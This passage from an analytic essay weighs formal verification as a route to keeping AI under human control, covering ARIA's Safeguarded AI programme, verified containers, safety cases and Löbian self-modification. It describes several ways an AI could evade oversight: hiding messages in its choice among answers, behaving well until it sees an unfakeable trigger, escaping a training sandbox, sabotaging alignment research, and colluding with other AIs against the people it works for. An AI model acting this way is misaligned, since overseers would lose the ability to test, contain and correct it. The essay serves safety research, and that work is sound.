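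Ammann also accepts that the approach doesn't suit chaotic systems or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and she doesn't think it is a promising way to make chatbots safe, because language is too open-ended. The approach suits power grids, supply chains and some research, where the science is well understood. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood systems to argue that the method is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that the method is needed.

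This is probably the most serious remaining objection. Ammann answers that many narrow uses could add up to a great deal, especially if they protect power and water supplies from hostile AI. She also proposes keeping a dangerous AI in a secure container and letting out only answers that the verifier has approved. An AI might still hide a message in its choice of answer. If eight schedules for a power grid are all safe, the choice among them can carry three bits of information. She suggests requiring a proof that only one answer is correct, so that the AI can only give it or decline. Few real tasks have a single correct answer, though, and another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would qualify.

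Dickson doubts that AI will help in time, because the hard part is writing the model and the specification, which come before the proof. Ammann expects AI assistants to help people write models, much as they already help programmers. AI now writes proofs well enough to settle the question of proof-writing in Ammann's favour. There is much less evidence that it can help write world models, and a proof checker can't verify that a model of an epidemic is accurate.

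Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, and not a similar one with a hidden flaw. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system running on tamper-resistant hardware. But a digital signature can't show that a factory built a chip exactly as designed, so Dickson seems right that people would also have to inspect the machines.

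In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro suggests a proof for DNA synthesis machines that wouldn't have to cover biology. A board of experts would approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. The machine then couldn't make a new sequence until the board had approved it.

### How ARIA's programme changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build a gatekeeper and test it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple, its first director, published the plan in early 2024 and divided the work into three areas:

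- Mathematicians and programmers would create a common language for world models, specifications and proofs, with software to check them.
- A single, highly secure organisation would adapt frontier models to write world models, find proofs and train controllers that could be verified.
- Other teams would try out the results on real problems, such as running a power grid or planning clinical trials.

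The plan's goal was a convincing demonstration in at least one field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. The plan was to choose fields with settled science, good measurements and no chaotic behaviour, so even a complete success would not have tested the hardest parts of the open world.

Dalrymple also hoped that countries and companies might agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers if they believed that a safe path existed. In his simple model of their incentives, agreeing could become rational if the path took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. He thought people currently expected about 30 years and 3%, and that a successful programme could change those expectations to 13 years and 6%.

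In November 2025 the programme dropped the second area. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the skills the specialised organisation was supposed to develop. He was already inclined to reject all the applicants when a colleague suggested stopping the work immediately. The programme would expand its tools instead, and his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

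ARIA then moved the third area's focus from physical applications to cybersecurity. It cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications but let existing projects finish. ARIA said rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper restrains an AI only if the AI's owner uses one, so if anyone can get a dangerous model without a gatekeeper, other people need defences against it.

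Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser. Ammann's new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives two reasons for the changes. AI had advanced faster than expected, so £18 million meant for adapting models went to the tools. A timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. The programme now aims to have large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and hardware, while people check the specifications and assumptions.

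Neither reason shows that gatekeepers don't work. ARIA stopped before anyone had trained the controllers or tested them against a detailed world model, so whether they work is as open a question as it was in 2024. ARIA said in 2025 that its "conviction in the vision" was unchanged, but that isn't evidence that they do work. Under its new thesis, ARIA still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, with a monitor and a backup controller much like those in the original plan.

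The change does count against the idea as a plan for the next few years. Its best-known supporters had money, a team and a detailed design, and they concluded that AI was moving too fast and that governments were unlikely to agree in time. They chose to work on secure software, which doesn't require a model of biology or human behaviour. Ammann also lists unsolved problems that the critics would recognise, including how an outsider can tell that a proof belongs to a particular system, and how much the programme can rely on AI agents if future models are less trustworthy than today's.

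The programme ends in late 2027. By then it may well have produced a verified firewall, which would be useful but not very surprising after the proofs about Signal. It is much less likely to have shown that people can write a world model good enough to let a powerful AI run a national power grid.

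## How would verified safety help to avoid loss of control?

A verified firewall and a gatekeeper for a national power grid would both count as verified safety, but they would differ greatly in how much they help keep AI under human control. Carlsmith judges a milestone by whether it is clear why reaching it would make the rest of the path much easier, and offers a simple model that helps to apply this test.

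In the model, each developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, which is the most powerful AI it could build and use safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range. Three "security factors" help with this:

- Safety progress extends the range, either by giving AIs better motives or by leaving them fewer ways to do harm.
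- Risk evaluation shows where the range ends and how close the frontier is, through tests, forecasts and a better scientific understanding of AI.
- Capability restraint stops the frontier from moving past the range, through caution, agreements or laws.

Carlsmith compares developing advanced AI to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. In this analogy, safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

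How much a proof would help depends partly on how often ordinary training produces AIs that scheme, meaning that they hide their real aims to gain power. A proof could help a great deal if scheming is common, because tests may then be badly misleading. If scheming is rare, tests will be fairly accurate and proofs will add little.

### Three grades of attainment

Scaled up to frontier AI, the three claims about the DNA machine become three possible versions of the milestone:

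| Grade | Example of a theorem | Closest results so far |
|---|---|---|
| A verified computing stack | Nothing the model sends can leave the data centre except through one monitored channel | Proofs about kernels, encryption and code that opens files |
| A proved limit on a frontier model's behaviour | For every possible input, the model stops work when it receives an authorised stop command | Limits on how often a 70-billion-parameter model's answers to one prompt fail a fixed check |
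| A bound on harm relative to a world model | If the world model is right, the AI has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout this year | Proofs about machines that 12 numbers or fewer can describe |

A computing stack is all the hardware and software that a model runs on. Verifying it would mainly contribute to what Carlsmith calls safety progress, which includes limiting an AI's options and "hardening" the wider world so that a rogue AI can break into fewer systems. It would also support restraint by making a model's weights harder to steal. If a company stops work on a dangerous model but a thief copies the weights, someone else can continue the work. A verified stack would contribute almost nothing to risk evaluation, because its theorems hold whatever the model does and so don't show what it would do if it escaped. The company would still have to deal with the harm a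 model can do through permitted channels, above all by giving advice.

A proved limit on behaviour would contribute most to risk evaluation, because developers could rely on it in situations they hadn't tested. Verification would also contribute to safety progress if developers could train large models to be easier to verify, as researchers already do with small image classifiers. Developers would still have to choose the right property to prove. Stopping on command is fairly easy to specify if the command arrives through a fixed channel, but a model that always stops when told to can still do a lot of damage before anyone gives the command.

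A bound on harm would raise all three factors. People could let a powerful AI act whenever it met the bound, they would have a number for the risk, and governments could write that number into an agreement. People would still have to keep the world model accurate and get every developer to accept the same limit. A bound that covered everything a superintelligent AI might do would be so close to Carlsmith's "victory" that it would hardly be a milestone. A bound for one power grid is more plausible but would make only that grid safer.

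The verified stack is therefore by far the nearest of the three, and it also leaves the most work to do afterwards.

### Inputs that no test reaches

Suppose a model behaves well unless its prompt contains the two prime factors of a certain 617-digit number. Nobody has factored the number, so no tester can write that prompt, and the model will pass every test. But if someone ever published the factors, the model could quickly detect them in a prompt by multiplying them together.

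Training is unlikely to produce such a precise trigger by accident. But a model trying to avoid detection could misbehave only after seeing a sign that testers can't fake, such as a valid digital signature from a company whose keys they don't have. More testing doesn't help against this, and a more capable model would find better signs.

A developer who requires a proof before release doesn't have to find the trigger. The statement "this model behaves acceptably on every input" is false for the model with the secret number, so a sound verifier will never prove it, and the developer won't release the model. This is probably the best argument for proofs about models as well as the software around them.

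For now, though, a verifier would also fail to prove the statement for a safe model of that size. The absence of a proof becomes a useful warning only once verifiers can prove the statement for most safe models.

### Using work from an AI that nobody trusts

In the fifth essay of the series, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to judge a piece of work, by examining the work itself or by examining the process that produced it. People rely heavily on the process with human colleagues, because they usually have good reason to think that a colleague is trying to do the job well. They have less evidence of this for an AI, so they have to examine its work more closely, which is difficult if the AI knows more than they do.

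A proof can be checked without trusting whoever wrote it, so nobody had to trust the agents that wrote the software proofs of 2026. This could help to avoid loss of control, because the AIs best able to help with safety may also be the ones people have most reason to suspect. A company could ask a possibly hostile model to write a container for the next model, provided the model also proved that the container met a specification. People would have to write that specification, because the company couldn't safely leave it to the model.

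### Proofs between rivals

One careful developer isn't enough to avoid loss of control if another is careless. Each may also take risks because it fears the other will get ahead. Carlsmith therefore counts credible ways to check commitments as part of capability restraint.

Outsiders currently have to take a lot on trust. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI can do, examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. In the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. Readers can see METR's conclusions but can't check most of the evidence behind them.

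A proof can convince a reader who trusts neither the company nor the assessor. But to check a proof about a model's weights, a rival would ordinarily need the weights, which the company most wants to protect. A neutral laboratory could check the proof instead, or the company could use a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Publishing the code and proofs for a container would be much simpler, since they reveal little about the model inside, but the rival would then need evidence that the company actually runs that code.

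AI systems might one day check each other directly. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyses a program that reads another program's code and cooperates if it can prove, within a set length, that the other will cooperate with it. Although each program's cooperation depends on the other's, two copies will both find a proof and cooperate if the permitted length is large enough. *Math for AI safety* (2026) warns that AIs able to read each other's code might also collude against the people they work for, in ways that people could neither match nor detect. Both papers deal with idealised programs, and nobody can yet prove such results about two large neural networks.

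### A proof as the condition for going further

A proposal OpenAI made on 30 November 2026 could give proofs a formal role. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen over time, but passing each threshold would require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

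*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman of OpenAI suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the sandbox meant to contain it during training. The pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is why OpenAI wants shared rules. But Altman and Brockman don't propose a number for the first limit, or anyone to enforce it. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, comments in *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) that this amounts to having no limits.

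Formal proofs could make the proposal's condition of "sufficient safeguards" more definite. The safeguards could include a proof, which any company or government can check, that the container meets an agreed specification. Rivals would then have less room to argue about whether a developer had met the condition. A verified sandbox might also have prevented OpenAI's agent from escaping, depending on how it got out.

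Developers would have a strong incentive to push for weak specifications, so someone else would have to write the specifications. The condition would also have to be achievable. If the rule required a proof that a frontier model had no hidden goals, it would amount to a ban, because nobody knows how to state that property, let alone prove it. Some people would welcome a ban, but companies that had agreed to a threshold might refuse to treat it as a ban.

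Proofs would more likely form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides such cases into claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. It lists formal methods as one of seven kinds of evidence, along with experiments, expert judgement and records of a system's performance in use.

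Suppose a company wants to run a new model on its own premises for a year. It argues that three things could go wrong, and puts a limit on the chance of each:

- The model breaks out of its container: 1%.
- The model sabotages its work and the monitors miss it: 3%.
- Staff follow bad advice from the model and give it more access: 2%.

The total risk is at most 6%. A proof about the container might cut the container's share of that risk from 1% to almost zero, which leaves at most about 5%. The proof is worth having, but after that the company would gain more by improving its monitors.

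Engineers have long used formal proofs in safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear power. Lee and colleagues explain why the traditional approach doesn't transfer easily to AI. Aircraft designers start from precise specifications and can list the possible failures systematically, while AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A supplier may also change its model without telling the companies that build products on it, and a proof about the old weights would then no longer apply.

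### Costs, competitors and time

Carlsmith warns against neglecting humbler measures. Better tests, monitoring and security could all reduce the risk soon, and many of the people who could work on proofs could work on these instead. The warning applies most to proofs about the behaviour of frontier models, which might take years of work and produce nothing usable. It applies less to verified software, because ordinary security needs the same kernels and encryption, and AI agents now do most of the proving. Carlsmith also thinks it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and is unhappy with plans that simply accept failure if it is. That is a reason to put some effort into proofs, even if humbler measures deserve more.

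Verified systems may also perform worse. Certified training makes image classifiers less accurate, and shields made some of Corsi and colleagues' simulated robots reach their goals less often. A developer that accepts such losses could fall behind one that doesn't. Verified software largely avoids this problem because the recent proofs are about existing compiled programs, which run as fast as before. For models, people would have to decide how much performance to give up. Carlsmith's "costly non-failure" allows for this choice, since getting fewer benefits from AI is much better than losing control of it.

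A harder problem is that the least careful developers are the least likely to use these methods. ARIA had judged a timely international agreement on gatekeepers unlikely when it moved its programme towards security. Even without an agreement, a hospital or power company that installs verified software is better protected against every AI, including those from careless developers. But a proof about one company's model doesn't protect anyone from another company's model, and only laws, agreements or pressure from customers could get careless developers to verify theirs.

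The most serious objection may be that proofs would come too late. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest results on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this length doubled every four months on METR's original chart, and the update found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Doubling every four months means growing eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two. If researchers needed two years to prove something about a frontier model, the model would be out of use by the time they finished.

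AI research is also speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speedup.

These figures leave doubt about how much time remains. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3. Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on work inside AI companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's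 own figure and 41 times Google's. If real work is this much harder for AI than test problems, there may be more time than the chart suggests.

Rapid AI progress also speeds up verification. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Proof-writing has the same advantage, but writing specifications does not. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So AI will probably keep speeding up proof-writing much more than it helps people decide what to prove. Verified software gains most from faster proofs because its specifications are the easiest to write.

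### Would the guarantee carry over to successors?

Developers often replace their models, so it matters which proofs still hold afterward. A proof about a kernel or a container holds for any model that runs inside it. A proof about a network covers only particular weights, so it no longer applies after retraining. A gatekeeper can check the actions of any AI, but a more capable AI may be better at finding plans that exploit errors in the world model.

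The problem becomes harder if AIs design their own successors or rewrite themselves. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out that an AI must start with a safety property and also have no motive to remove it later. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties doesn't want to change them, so that they repeat over time as tiles repeat across a floor.

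An AI might achieve this by accepting a successor only with a proof that the successor is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents of this kind and found a serious difficulty, the Löbian obstacle. It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a set of axioms strong enough to reason about its own proofs, and let □P mean "T proves P". Then:

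if T proves (□P → P), T also proves P

The part in brackets means "if T proves P, then P is true". *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that the full formula prevents a proof system from proving this about a statement unless it can already prove the statement itself.

*Working through a small tiling result* shows the effect with a program that has two decisions to make: whether to accept some chocolate, and whether to accept another program as its successor. Its designer wants it, and every later program in the chain, to accept the chocolate. Call a program good if it accepts the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The trouble arises as follows:

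1. The program accepts a successor only if it can prove from T that the successor is good.
2. Someone offers it an exact copy of itself. To accept, it has to prove that the copy accepts only good successors.
3. The copy accepts any program that T proves to be good. So the original has to prove that whenever T proves a program good, that program really is good.
4. This must hold even for a program Z that refuses chocolate. The original therefore has to prove "if T proves that Z is good, then Z is good".
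5. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that Z is good. But Z refuses chocolate, so T has proved something false.

If its axioms are true, the program can't accept even an exact copy of itself. It can accept a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, because a stronger set of axioms can prove that a weaker one is reliable. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes how every generation then has to use a weaker theory than the one before. Suppose each theory adds to the one below it the assumption that everything the lower one proves is true. If a program starts ten levels up, its descendant ten generations later is at the bottom and can't accept any successor.

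*Working through a small tiling result* also gives a way around the problem that someone had suggested 13 years earlier. It redefines a good program as one that accepts the chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves to be good in this same new sense. The copy meets this condition because it never accepts a program without such a proof, so the original can accept the copy. The original no longer has to show that all future proofs are right, only that each accepted successor will have one. But the fix is fragile. The program still rejects a successor that needs only a proof that such a proof exists, even though that successor would be safe if the axioms were true.

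There is a parallel in pure mathematics. Gödel proved that ordinary arithmetic, if it is consistent, can't prove the formula that expresses its own consistency. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2024) gives a procedure that takes any derivation and proves that the derivation contains no contradiction, together with a proof in arithmetic that the procedure always works. This doesn't contradict Gödel, because the procedure deals with derivations one at a time. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) notes that proofs of this kind add no new theorems to arithmetic.

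Others change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself, and offers two that don't.

Demski and colleagues use probabilities, to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply. They consider an agent that chooses its whole plan of action in advance, to get the best expected result. For every plan that involves rewriting itself, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting. They assume that the world is "fair", meaning that results depend only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks. The two plans then score equally, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. But it might be indifferent between them, and the fairness assumption could easily fail. For example, a government might ban AIs with a certain design however well they behaved.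 The result would also preserve bad goals just as much as good ones. Demski and colleagues call their results preliminary sketches and say that such theorems are far from giving practical advice.

In practice, people can avoid much of the difficulty by having a fixed checker outside the AI approve each successor. The AI then never has to prove that its own reasoning is reliable, and people assume that the axioms are true, as mathematicians do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) similarly suggests restricting which parts of its code a self-modifying AI may rewrite. The drawbacks are that the AI can't improve the checker or the axioms, and that somebody has to stop it from bypassing them.

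The obstacle also matters less for today's models, which are trained networks and don't choose their successors by looking for proofs. The more ordinary problem is that their developers have no proof about the first model to pass on to its successors.

### Compared with automated alignment research

Carlsmith is more interested in another milestone, AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Alignment research is the work of making AIs behave as people intend. Carlsmith argues that building such systems is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, because anyone who could build a safe superintelligence could also build these systems. It is probably much easier, and the systems would work far faster than human researchers.

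Automated research passes Carlsmith's test more clearly than formal verification does, because automated researchers could work on whatever problems remained, including unforeseen ones, whereas a proof helps only with the property it covers. But the AIs might sabotage their research, or deliberately do it badly, without anyone noticing. Proofs could partly address this weakness. Carlsmith is therefore most optimistic about research that people can check by experiments or formal methods. He would use AI to do a huge amount of that first, then use the results to make it safe to automate the harder, more conceptual research. A verified container would also reduce the danger of running the automated researchers.

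Automated researchers could in turn look for better explanations of networks, train models that are easier to verify, and draft world models. But deciding whether a formula captures honesty is conceptual research, which Carlsmith expects to be the hardest kind to evaluate. People can do little except think about it, and they already disagree about which existing alignment research is good.
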